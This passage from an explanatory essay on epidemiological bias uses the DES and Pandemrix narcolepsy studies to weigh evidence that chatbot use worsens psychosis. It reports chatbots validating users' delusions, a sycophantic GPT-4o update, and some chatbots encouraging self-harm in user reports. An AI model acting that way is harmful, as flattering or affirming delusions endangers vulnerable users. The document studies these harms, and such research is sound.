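The DES research also shows how large a selection ratio can get in practice. Many exposed women had adenosis, a tissue change that can precede the cancer. IARC reports that studies which found exposed women through medical records put its prevalence at 34% to 35%. In a study where many of the women had been referred because of other DES-related abnormalities, it was 88%. If the lower figure is right, women with adenosis were about 14 times as likely as other exposed women to enter the second study. (Some of the gap may come from the record-based studies, which took biopsies only when an examination showed something unusual.)

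### Narcolepsy after a flu vaccine

Finland began using Pandemrix, a vaccine against pandemic H1N1 influenza, in October 2009. Within months, sleep specialists were seeing unusually many children with narcolepsy, a chronic disorder that causes extreme daytime sleepiness and often sudden muscle weakness. In *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy*, Partinen, Saarenpää-Heikkilä and colleagues (2012) described 54 children diagnosed in 2010, of whom 50 had received the vaccine in the eight months before their symptoms began.

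About three-quarters of all Finnish children had the vaccine, so it is weak evidence that 50 of the 54 children with narcolepsy had been vaccinated. The paper's stronger evidence was a 17-fold rise in the annual incidence of narcolepsy among under-17s, though that could have other causes, including the influenza itself.

In *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence of Childhood Narcolepsy*, Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012) used Finland's permanent identity codes to link vaccination records to hospital diagnoses for all 915,854 residents born from 1991 to 2005. Each child counted as unvaccinated until the date of the injection and as vaccinated afterwards. The main analysis found 46 cases of narcolepsy in 510,874 vaccinated person-years and 7 in 986,195 unvaccinated person-years. The rates were 9.0 and 0.7 per 100,000 person-years, a ratio of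 12.7 (95% interval 6.1 to 30.8).

The same data give the absolute risk. At the unvaccinated rate, the 688,566 vaccinated children would have had about 3.6 cases. They had 46, so about 42 were extra, or about 1 for every 16,000 vaccinated children.

### When publicity speeds up diagnosis

On 16 August 2010 Swedish authorities announced a possible link between Pandemrix and narcolepsy. Narcolepsy can go undiagnosed for years, so a study that ends early catches only some of the cases. If parents of vaccinated children read the news and see a doctor sooner, the study will catch more of theirs:

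apparent relative risk = true relative risk × (share of vaccinated cases diagnosed in time / share of unvaccinated cases diagnosed in time)

Suppose the vaccine is harmless, and two equally large groups of children, one vaccinated and one unvaccinated, have 20 cases each. Doctors would normally diagnose 10 in each group before the study ends. If the news raises the number diagnosed in the vaccinated group to 16, the vaccine appears to increase the risk by 60%.

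Publicity sped up diagnosis in Finland. The average delay between referral and diagnosis was 122 days for children referred before the announcement and 42 days for those referred afterwards. Nohynek and colleagues therefore ended their main analysis on 15 August 2010. They dated onset from the first time a health professional recorded the child's sleepiness, because parents might later misremember symptoms as starting after the injection. They also tried ending follow-up on 22 February 2010, when one of them first asked colleagues whether a case could be linked to H1N1. The lower confidence limit stayed above 1 for every combination of cutoff and onset definition except the one that used this earliest cutoff and dated onset from diagnosis.

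Publicity could hardly explain the whole result. For a harmless vaccine to produce a ratio of 12.7, doctors would have had to miss at least 92% of cases in unvaccinated people while finding every case in vaccinated people.

Miller, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Risk of narcolepsy in children and young people*, found a gap in this kind of safeguard. A child whose symptoms began before the publicity still enters the data only after a diagnosis, and publicity may hasten that diagnosis. Their English study therefore included only children diagnosed by July 2011, before the British public had taken much interest. (The first spike in British internet searches for "narcolepsy" came that December.)

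They still counted children as exposed only if the vaccine came before their first symptoms. Using the date of diagnosis instead would wrongly include children who were already ill when vaccinated. It would also make any link in time between vaccine and illness harder to detect, because the delay before diagnosis varies so much.

Instead of recruiting controls, Miller and colleagues compared the vaccinated share of cases with vaccine coverage among children of the same age and medical risk group, which they took from general practice records. The odds ratio was 14.4 (4.3 to 48.5). To get an absolute risk, they used the formula

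extra cases = vaccinated cases × (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

With 10 vaccinated cases, this gives 9.3 extra cases. The paper divides these by the number of doses given, between 534,400 and 668,000 depending on how many cases the study missed, and reports a rate of 1 in 57,500 to 1 in 52,000 doses. ECDC's *Association of receipt of Pandemrix™ and narcolepsy in children and adolescents in the UK (England)*, a commentary by the EU's disease control agency, repeats this range. But 668,000 divided by 9.3 is about 72,000, so the 52,000 appears to be a slip.

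Miller and colleagues also noticed that about seven fewer unvaccinated children with onset in 2010 had a diagnosis by July 2011 than they had expected. Adding seven hypothetical unvaccinated cases cut the odds ratio for onset within six months of vaccination from 16.2 to 8.3.

Stowe, Andrews and colleagues (2020) confirmed that suspicion in *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England*, after returning to three sleep centres once the slower diagnoses had come in. The odds ratio for onset within six months of vaccination was now about 8. The median time from first symptoms to diagnosis was 1.49 years for vaccinated children and 2.19 years for the others. Some of that difference may reflect a more abrupt illness rather than publicity.

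| Study | Relative risk or odds ratio | Extra cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finland, onset by August 2010 | 12.7 | 1 in 16,000 vaccinated |
| England, diagnosed by July 2011 | 14.4 | 1 in 57,500 to 72,000 doses (recalculated) |
| England, eight years on, onset within a year of vaccination | 6.65 | 1 in 34,500 doses |

Longer follow-up in England lowered the estimated relative risk but raised the estimated absolute risk. The early study had missed cases in both groups, but proportionately more among the unvaccinated. That imbalance inflated the relative risk, while the missed vaccinated cases made the harm look rarer than it was. A sample can therefore overstate the relative risk of an exposure and still undercount the people harmed.

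Stowe and colleagues also tested whether the vaccine had only brought forward narcolepsy that would have developed anyway. If it had, vaccinated children should have had fewer new cases than others in later years. The odds ratio stayed close to 1 from the second year to the eighth, although the numbers were too small to rule out a modest drop.

### Comparing people with themselves

People who accept a vaccine may differ from those who don't in ways that nobody has measured. The self-controlled case series avoids this problem by using only people who had the outcome and comparing different periods in each person's life.

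Suppose someone's usual rate of an event is λ, and an exposure multiplies it by ρ during a risk window of length w. The rest of the observation period has length b. Given that the person had one event, the probability that it fell inside the window is

λρw / (λρw + λb) = ρw / (ρw + b)

The person's baseline rate λ cancels, and so do the effects of anything about the person that stays constant, such as genes or childhood. If 20 people are each observed for a year that includes a three-month window, and 10 of their 20 events fall inside the window, the estimate of ρ, the event rate inside the window divided by the rate outside it, is (10/3) / (10/9) = 3.

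Miller and colleagues obtained a relative incidence of 9.9 (2.1 to 47.9) this way, but only after extending the baseline period back to October 2008 to include more unexposed time. When cases are few, results can also vary between methods. Montplaisir, Petit and colleagues (2014), in *Risk of Narcolepsy Associated with Inactivated Adjuvanted (AS03) A/H1N1 (2009) Pandemic Influenza Vaccine*, identified 24 cases in a Quebec study of a similar vaccine. They estimated a relative risk of 4.32 with a cohort analysis, 2.07 with a self-controlled case series and 1.48 with a case–control comparison. The intervals for the last two included 1.

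*Core Concepts*, a review of self-controlled designs by Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025), explains that the method needs an exposure with a short-lived effect and an outcome with a precise date. The method overestimates the effect if events soon after exposure are more likely to be recorded. Because it includes only cases, it can't give an absolute risk without outside information on how many people were exposed.

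### What carries over to chatbots

Much of the same arithmetic works for chatbots. Suppose that a region's hospitals admit 200 chatbot users with a first episode of psychosis in a year, and a case–control study estimates the relative risk from chatbot use at 1.25. The English formula attributes 40 of those admissions to chatbots. If the region has 500,000 users, the risk attributable to chatbots is 8 admissions per 100,000 users a year. A company could find controls for such a study among its own users if it compared different levels of use instead of use with non-use.

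Chat logs could also date the start of an illness more accurately than medical records. Each message has a timestamp, so researchers could look for the first signs of delusion in text written before the user had heard of "AI psychosis", and exclude cases identified after the publicity began.

The exposure is much harder to handle. A Pandemrix injection was a single event with a date, whereas chatbot use ranges from one question a month to hundreds of messages a day, and the user chooses how much. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has no unexposed period to use as a baseline. Researchers could compare a person's heavier and lighter weeks, but they would have to assume that the effect of a heavy week fades quickly, which doesn't fit a delusion that builds up over months.

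Because users choose when to use a chatbot, the illness may also cause the exposure, which is called reverse causation. Early psychosis can cause sleeplessness and withdrawal from other people, and someone in that state may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night. Suppose someone normally uses a chatbot heavily in 20% of weeks, and early symptoms raise this to 60% in the weeks before a hospital admission. The odds of heavy use are then six times as high before the admission as at other times, even if the chatbot had no effect on the illness.

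Self-controlled studies can partly correct for outcomes that change later exposure. *A self-controlled case series study to measure the risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* started observation at the event because people couldn't attend one after a positive test. This doesn't help when the first symptoms come before heavy chatbot use and have no clear date.

Chatbots also change while people are using them. Stowe and colleagues could confirm the vaccine's batch number for 37 of 44 recipients, but a chatbot user may not know which model answered, and a company can change a model's behaviour without announcing it. A risk estimated for GPT-4o in early 2025 may not apply to its successors. If companies published the dates of these changes, researchers could use them to study harm, because users don't choose when an update arrives and their early symptoms can't cause one.

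A check of 1,000 randomly chosen people in Finland's vaccination register found only four errors, but no registry records who used a chatbot or how much. AI companies have records of use but generally not of diagnoses, while hospitals record diagnoses but generally not chatbot use. Asking patients is a poor substitute, since people who blame a chatbot may overestimate how much they used it.

White and colleagues also lacked exposure data for DES, because cancer registries don't record what a patient's mother took. They treated all American women born from 1947 to 1971 as potentially exposed, which they acknowledge could dilute or hide the true effect. If 3% of a generation had an exposure that multiplied their risk by 39, the generation's overall rate would be only about 2.1 times the normal rate. Comparing rates of psychosis before and after ChatGPT arrived would dilute any effect of intensive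 use in the same way.

Large effects are also easier to detect despite bias. Clear-cell cancer was almost unknown in young women, and childhood narcolepsy was very rare, so a few dozen extra cases stood out. Psychosis and suicidal crises were common long before chatbots, so extra cases are harder to notice. The early English estimate of the narcolepsy risk was about twice too high, but an eightfold risk remained after the correction. If intensive chatbot use raised the risk of psychosis by 20%, the same twofold bias would make the increase look like 140%, and an equal bias in the other direction would make chatbots appear to protect people.

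## 185 reports sent to a support group

Drug regulators accept reports of suspected side effects from anyone and have long experience of what such reports can and can't show. A rough equivalent for chatbots is a web form run by the Human Line Project, the support group that also supplied some of the nineteen chat logs. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the responses submitted between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026.

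Of the 237 responses, 137 were first-hand accounts from people describing their own experience, and 100 were second-hand accounts from relatives, partners, friends and others. The researchers dropped duplicates, blanks and responses with too little detail, leaving 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements.

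The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, or 55%. In 50 of those, the account also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Hospital admissions appear in 39 reports and job losses in 31, and four second-hand reports concern deaths by suicide. The raters recorded intensive use in 42 reports, defined as use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or overnight.

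The reports, unlike the nineteen chat logs, didn't have to show delusions to be included, and only a little over half did. Even among people who report harm from a chatbot, many describe something other than a delusion.

The 55% is approximate because the raters disagreed about whether delusions were present in 54 of the 185 reports. Their agreement rate was 70.8%, and Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.52. The accounts were short and often didn't show how firmly the person held a belief or whether they had tested it against reality. The figure of 50 for validation may be too low, because not every respondent was asked whether the chatbot had agreed with them, and some writers of the other 52 accounts may have left it out.

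Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary signal detection and say they indicate neither prevalence nor causation. The standard definition of a "signal" in drug safety is information that suggests a new, possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, and that is convincing enough to justify checking (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). The 185 reports easily meet that definition.

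### Relatives and users report different things

First-hand and second-hand accounts differ so much that they could almost come from studies of different problems.

| Feature of the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
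| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Loss of insight means people don't recognise their own beliefs or behaviour as signs of illness. Someone in that state has little reason to fill in a form about harm, so a relative usually does. This probably explains much of the 37.9-point gap. Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may also write about more severe or conspicuous cases. The nearly equal rates of hospital admission are some evidence against that, although admission is only one measure of severity.

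Relatives seldom see the conversations, so their reports can miss what the chatbot said. Only one of the 90 second-hand accounts describes the chatbot encouraging harm, compared with 20 of the 95 first-hand ones.

The two groups also answered different questions. Relatives answered a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves or stopped engaging in real-world relationships. For people reporting their own case, isolation was one of 14 boxes in a list of harms. Some of the 53.9-point gap in isolation must come from this difference, and there's no way to tell how much. The second-hand form also had a question on whether the person thought the AI was conscious, while the first-hand form only had one on whether the AI had claimed to be conscious.

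The share of isolated people in the whole collection therefore depends on who happened to write in. If w is the proportion of second-hand reports, then

share isolated = w × 84.4% + (1 − w) × 30.5%

With 90 second-hand reports out of 185, this gives the published 57%. The figure would have been 41% if relatives had sent a fifth of the reports and 74% if they had sent four-fifths. Harmed users could have had the same experiences in all three cases. Correcting w wouldn't help much, since neither group represents people who have lost insight and have nobody close enough to notice.

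Who files the report may also affect how often earlier illness shows up. Raters suspected a first episode of mental illness in 58.9% of second-hand accounts and 31.6% of first-hand ones. But only the first-hand form included a question about previous medical or mental health history. If relatives left out an old diagnosis because nobody asked, some relapses will look like new illnesses.

### What regulators have learned about voluntary reports

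In March 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, began merging several databases of voluntary and manufacturer reports into one. The old databases received about 6 million reports a year. Even with that many, the FDA warns that they can't be used to estimate how often an event occurs, because many are duplicates or incomplete, nobody has verified them, and the product may not have caused the event.

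Most side effects never reach such a database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies, compared voluntary reports with the results of intensive searches for the same reactions. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Estimating the number of reactions from the number of reports would therefore mean multiplying by about 17 at the median, 5.6 at the lower quartile and 50 at the upper quartile. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median unreported share was 85%, which gives a multiplier of nearly 7.

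Applying any of these multipliers to the 185 reports would be a mistake. The reviewed studies concerned medicines, which patients usually get from a doctor who knows a reporting system exists. A small support group that started in 2025 might hear of a much smaller share of cases. Using the multipliers also assumes that each report describes a real reaction, and nobody has checked this for the chatbot reports.

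News coverage can quickly change the number of reports. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted 6 reports a month about the generic before the press covered it, 25.5 a month during a period of newspaper stories and 79.25 a month during television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

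The drug was the same throughout, and MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a drug to cause symptoms develop them or blame the drug for symptoms they already had. Some patients may also have had the symptoms all along and learned from the news that they could report them. Monthly totals can't separate these explanations. Publicity had a similar effect on narcolepsy diagnoses, but those researchers could exclude data from after the announcement. The Human Line Project's form opened after the publicity had begun, and some people found the group through news stories. A man in a Pulitzer Center story, for example, came across an article about its founder.

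### Comparing products without counting their users

Voluntary reports contain nothing about people who used a product and had no problem. Drug-safety researchers partly get around this with disproportionality analysis, which compares reports with other reports. They sort the database into a 2×2 table:

| | Reports of the event of interest | Reports of other events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product of interest | a | b |
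| All other products | c | d |

Two common measures are the reporting odds ratio and the proportional reporting ratio:

reporting odds ratio = (a × d) / (b × c)

proportional reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

A common rule treats the result as a signal if there are at least three reports of the combination and the lower 95% confidence limit is above 1.

About 126 of the 185 chatbot reports involved ChatGPT, and 102 involved delusions. Suppose, using an invented split, that 80 of the ChatGPT reports describe delusions and 46 don't, while 22 of the other 59 do and 37 don't. The reporting odds ratio is (80 × 37) / (46 × 22), or about 2.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 5.6. The proportional reporting ratio is 63.5% divided by 37.3%, or 1.7. By the usual rule, this would be a signal linking ChatGPT to delusions, although 185 reports is very few for this kind of analysis.

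As in a case–control study, some differences in reporting cancel out of the odds ratio. It stays the same if ChatGPT has more users, or if people become more willing to report delusions regardless of which chatbot they used. But publicity about a particular combination of chatbot and harm can distort the ratio, which Cutroneo and colleagues call notoriety bias. If news stories about ChatGPT and delusions doubled only the reports of that combination, the ratio would rise from 2.9 to 5.8 with no change in anyone's risk.

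A safe product can also have a high ratio. In the invented table, halving the number of ChatGPT reports about other harms, from 46 to 23, would double the ratio even though the number of delusions stayed at 80. If users of companion apps mostly report dependence or heartbreak, delusions will make up a small share of those apps' reports, and ChatGPT will look disproportionately linked to delusions. For such reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the method to compare the safety of different drugs. They also prefer healthcare databases for studying events that are common anyway, and psychosis and suicidal crises fit that description better than a very rare drug reaction does.

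ChatGPT's 68.1% share of the reports is harder still to interpret, because it is a bare count. If users of every chatbot were equally likely to report harm, and u were ChatGPT's share of use, the risk from ChatGPT relative to the risk from other chatbots would be

relative risk = (0.681 / 0.319) / (u / (1 − u))

| ChatGPT's share of use | Risk relative to other chatbots |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.1 |
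| 68.1% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.24 |

Morrin and colleagues suggest that the 126 reports involving ChatGPT may simply reflect its market share. Depending on the share assumed, those reports would make ChatGPT twice as dangerous as its competitors or about a quarter as dangerous. It isn't obvious which share to use. If harm comes mostly from long, emotional conversations, ChatGPT's share of those matters, and it could differ a lot from its share of users.

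It is also doubtful that users of each chatbot were equally likely to send a report. The form listed ChatGPT first, alongside three companion or role-play services, while users of Claude, Gemini or Grok had to choose "Other" and type in a name. ChatGPT users may also have recognised themselves more readily in news stories about ChatGPT.

### Why so many cases began in mid-2025

Only 86 of the 185 reports give the month the harm began, and most of those dates fall between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree and flatter. That month, ChatGPT also gained the ability to draw on earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues mention both changes and say the cluster may simply reflect growth in chatbot use.

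The dates when the form was open could produce a similar cluster on their own. Suppose that 60 cases begin every month and that everyone affected reports their case after a delay of one to six months, with each delay equally likely. A form open from August to January would receive all 60 cases that began in July. It would receive 30 of those from April, because half the people would have been ready to report before the form opened, and 30 of those from October, because half would not be ready until after it closed. In total, 75% of the reported cases would have begun between April and September, even though the same number began every month.

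Real delays are surely less regular, and the sycophantic update may well have done harm. Comparing platforms could help show its effect, because the dates of the form affect everyone's reports alike, while a change to GPT-4o should produce a sharper peak among ChatGPT users. With only 86 dated reports, perhaps a third of them about other chatbots, the difference would have to be large to be detectable. It would also help to know which model each person used, but neither version of the form covered this.

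### Estimating the cases that nobody reported

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and then making a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the lake's fish. Epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture and apply it to lists of patients.

Suppose N people have been harmed, n1 of them are on one list, n2 are on another and m are on both. If being on one list has no effect on the chance of being on the other, the first list should contain the same share of the second list as it does of all cases. So m / n2 = n1 / N, which gives

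N = n1 × n2 / m

As an invented example, suppose that news stories and court records contain 60 cases, 20 of which are also among the support group's 185 reports. The estimated total is then 185 × 60 / 20 = 555. The two lists together contain 225 different people, so another 330 would be on neither. The estimate is sensitive to the size of the overlap, rising to 740 with 15 shared cases and falling to 444 with 25.

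Matching errors have the same effect as chance. If researchers failed to recognise 5 of the 20 shared cases, they would also get 740. They could easily miss matches here, because the Human Line Project removed names and other identifiers before it handed over the reports. Lists built from news stories may count incidents instead of people. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records a study of 54,000 Danish patients as a single incident.

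The assumption that the lists are independent is almost certainly false. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a man who contacted the support group after reading about one of its founders in a newspaper and is now a moderator there. A man profiled in The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) also belongs to the group's online community. Newspaper readers join the group, where journalists can find people to interview.

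Extra overlap caused by publicity makes the estimate too low. Suppose the true number of cases is 1,110. If the lists were independent, about 10 of the 60 people in news and court records would also be among the 185. If publicity doubles the overlap to 20, the formula gives 555, half the true number. In general, if people in the news and court records are k times as likely as harmed people overall to be among the 185, the estimate is the true number divided by k.

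The same thing can happen without publicity, because some cases are more conspicuous than others. If 100 dramatic cases each have a 50% chance of appearing on a given list, and 900 quieter ones each have a 5% chance, each list will contain about 95 cases, with about 27 on both. The formula then gives roughly 330 cases, a third of the true 1,000.

Being on one list can also make a case less likely to appear on the other. A bereaved family that sues may follow a lawyer's advice not to describe the case to anyone else, which would shrink the overlap and push the estimate up. The publicity effect is probably stronger, but that is a guess, so 555 is not a safe minimum.

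No formula can estimate how many people have no chance of appearing on either list. A man who lives alone, still believes what the chatbot told him and has never heard of the support group won't report himself, and nobody else will report him. If there were 2,000 people like him, both lists and their overlap would be the same, and the estimate would still be 555. A third list would help only if he could be on it. Hospital records might include him, since a doctor can admit someone who sees nothing wrong and whose family has never blamed a chatbot.

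## Searches of psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

Psychiatric records cover some of the people who would never report their own harm to a support group, and hospitals can count all the patients they treat. Researchers who searched such records for harm linked to chatbots found it in about 0.07% of patients in Denmark and 0.013% in Tennessee. Both searches could find only harm that a clinician had heard about and recorded.

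### Two keyword searches

For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. The records held more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, according to *AI and mental health*, a news article on the study (Petrova, 2026). The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which they collected by asking ChatGPT how people usually mistype its name (Petrova, 2026).

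The search turned up 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. It had worsened delusions in 11 of them. Six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five had an eating disorder that calorie counting with a chatbot made worse.

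Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, used notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, dated from December 2022 to mid-April 2026. They started with 578,058 records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care. They kept patients whose notes contained an AI-related keyword and who had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes and discarded incidental matches, which left 187 encounters with 73 patients. (The raters read more notes than that, since 187 is what remained after they had finished discarding.)

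The raters sorted the 73 patients into three groups. They agreed 86.1% of the time, and a third rater decided the remaining cases. In 28 patients, chatbot use had worsened the psychosis, which the researchers called AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes contained no evidence of chatbot use. The other 17 had used AI in a neutral way, such as searching for recipes.

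Bergson and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in the 28 cases of AI psychosis. In 18 it was an "amplifier", which worsened symptoms the patient already had. In six it was the "object" of the delusion. In only three was it a "catalyst", which set off symptoms in someone previously healthy. In none was it a "coauthor", which develops a harmful story together with the user. One case fitted none of the four roles.

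### Why the Danish figure is five times higher

The table adds 95% intervals, calculated from the Poisson distribution.

| What counts as a case | Cases | Share of patients | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark: any potentially harmful consequence | 38 | 0.070% | 0.050% to 0.097% |
| Denmark: worsened delusions | 11 | 0.020% | 0.010% to 0.036% |
| Vanderbilt: AI psychosis, or delusions about AI without documented use | 56 | 0.026% | 0.020% to 0.034% |
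| Vanderbilt: AI psychosis | 28 | 0.013% | 0.009% to 0.019% |
| Vanderbilt: chatbot as catalyst | 3 | 0.0014% | 0.0003% to 0.0041% |

The Danish share, 0.070%, is 5.4 times Vanderbilt's 0.013%, but the Danish researchers also counted suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, while the Vanderbilt researchers counted only psychosis. The Danish share for worsened delusions alone is 1.6 times Vanderbilt's share for AI psychosis. The 95% interval for that ratio is about 0.8 to 3.2, so the two shares could easily be the same.

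The two results could also match by coincidence, because the searches differed in other ways. The Danish one ended ten months earlier, before most clinicians had much reason to ask about chatbots. It also used fewer search terms. At Vanderbilt, the notes mentioned ChatGPT by name in only 15 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, so a search for "ChatGPT" and "chatbot" might have missed up to 13 of them.

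Bergson and colleagues looked for cases only among patients with a psychotic disorder, but divided the number of cases by all 215,712 patients in mental health care. If 5% of those patients had such a disorder (a hypothetical figure), the share of cases among them would be 0.26%, twenty times the published share.

The paper describes 0.013% as converging with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages). The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the Vanderbilt count covers 40 months and includes only patients whose clinicians blamed a chatbot for making their psychosis worse, while OpenAI's weekly figures don't separate such cases from psychosis in general.

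### The first-episode finding

Of Vanderbilt's 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those with delusions about AI but no documented use of it, and 18% of the neutral group. First-episode patients weren't necessarily healthy before. Of all 28 patients with AI psychosis, 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital before and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

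Like the percentages from the nineteen chat logs, the 61% is a share of cases, not a risk. If first-episode patients made up 10% of everyone with psychosis at Vanderbilt, their risk was about 14 times that of the other patients, but if they made up 61%, the risks were equal. Psychotic disorders often last for years, so the share is probably well below 61% and the risk is probably higher early in the illness.

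In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that this is because people in the early stages of psychosis want to make sense of what is happening to them, and a chatbot gives them answers. Note-taking could also account for some of the pattern, since clinicians often ask new patients in detail about the preceding weeks but might not do so with someone who has had schizophrenia for twenty years.

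### Patients in care are not chatbot users

Many of the 54,000 Danish patients never used a chatbot, and most chatbot users aren't psychiatric patients. Even estimating a rate for chatbot users in psychiatric care would require knowing how many patients use chatbots, and clinical notes are a very poor guide to that.

Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, asked consecutive new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 812 patients answered, of whom 245 (30.1%) had done so. Another 236 skipped the question. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a Dutch survey with a broadly similar result, in which 38% of 771 adults with a past or present mental health condition had talked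 to generative AI about psychological complaints.

The Danish search found a chatbot mentioned for any reason in the notes of only 126 of 54,000 patients, or 0.23%, about 1/130 of the German figure. The comparison is rough, because the Danish records go back to before ChatGPT existed and the Danish and German patients had different illnesses. But even if only 3% of the Danish patients had ever used a chatbot, the notes left out chatbot use for more than nine in ten of those users.

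Clinicians are much more likely to write down that ChatGPT agreed with a patient's paranoia than that it suggested a recipe, so it would be wrong to multiply the 38 harmed patients by 130, which would give about 4,900, or 9% of everyone in care. Nobody has measured how much more likely clinicians are to record harmful use than harmless use. If 30% of the Danish patients used chatbots and harmful use was 100 times as likely to be recorded, the 38 harmful cases among 126 mentions imply that about 0.4% of chatbot-using patients were harmed and that clinicians recorded just over half of those cases. If harmful use was only 10 times as likely to be recorded, about 4% were harmed and clinicians recorded one case in 18.

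### Where cases drop out

Some harmed people never see a psychiatrist. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that four in ten American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year got no mental health care. People with delusions may also not seek care because they don't recognize that they are ill.

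When patients do reach a clinic, their records will mention chatbots only if the subject comes up. Danish clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, and Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, say that no standard way of asking has yet become part of routine psychiatric assessment. Patients often don't volunteer the information. McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, and 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Some patients mention the chatbot but not what they discussed with it, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review. Without that detail, a clinician can't judge whether the chatbot is reinforcing a delusion.

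The clinician then has to record the chatbot use in words the search will match. The Danish search would have missed a note that said only "Gemini" or "AI". These losses compound. Suppose half of all harmed users are in care, half of those discuss the chatbot with a clinician, clinicians record half of those discussions, and the keywords match half of the resulting notes. The search then finds only about 63 of every 1,000 harmed users.

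The share of cases missing from the records can also shrink over time, which looks like an increase in harm. The Danish researchers saw a clear rise in notes about harmful chatbot use. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, says in Aarhus University's press release *New research* that part of the rise is probably due to greater awareness among staff.

Missing cases lower the count, but the count can also include patients whose illness led them to use a chatbot heavily, rather than the reverse. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, compares heavy chatbot use to one patient's frequent showers, which are an early sign of mania. If many of the recorded cases are like this, the notes could undercount patients whose delusions involve a chatbot and still overcount those whom a chatbot made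 ill.

### Berkson's bias

Comparing rates of psychosis between patients who use chatbots heavily and those who do not can mislead because of Berkson's bias. This bias arises when the exposure and the illness both affect who reaches hospital. The two can then be associated among patients even if they are unrelated in the population.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 10% use chatbots heavily and 1% have psychosis, and the two are unrelated. Psychosis leads half of those who have it into care. Among people without psychosis, 5% of heavy users and 2% of other people are in care, perhaps because lonely or anxious people use chatbots more and see therapists more.

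| Group | People | Share in care | Number in care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users with psychosis | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Heavy users without psychosis | 9,900 | 5% | 495 |
| Others with psychosis | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Others without psychosis | 89,100 | 2% | 1,782 |

In the population, 1% of both heavy chatbot users and other people have psychosis. Among people in care, 9% of heavy users (50 of 545) and 20% of others (450 of 2,232) have it. A researcher with only the hospital's records would conclude that heavy chatbot use protects people from psychosis.

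Let s11 be the share in care among heavy users with psychosis, s10 among heavy users without it, s01 among other people with psychosis and s00 among everyone else. Then

odds ratio in care = true odds ratio × (s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01)

In the example, the last factor is (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.4. The bias can also go the other way. The factor is 1.6 if all-night chatbot sessions alarm relatives, so that 80% of heavy users with psychosis reach care instead of 50%, and heavy use doesn't change the chance of being in care for people without psychosis. It equals 1 only if heavy use multiplies the chance of being in care by the same amount in people with and without psychosis.

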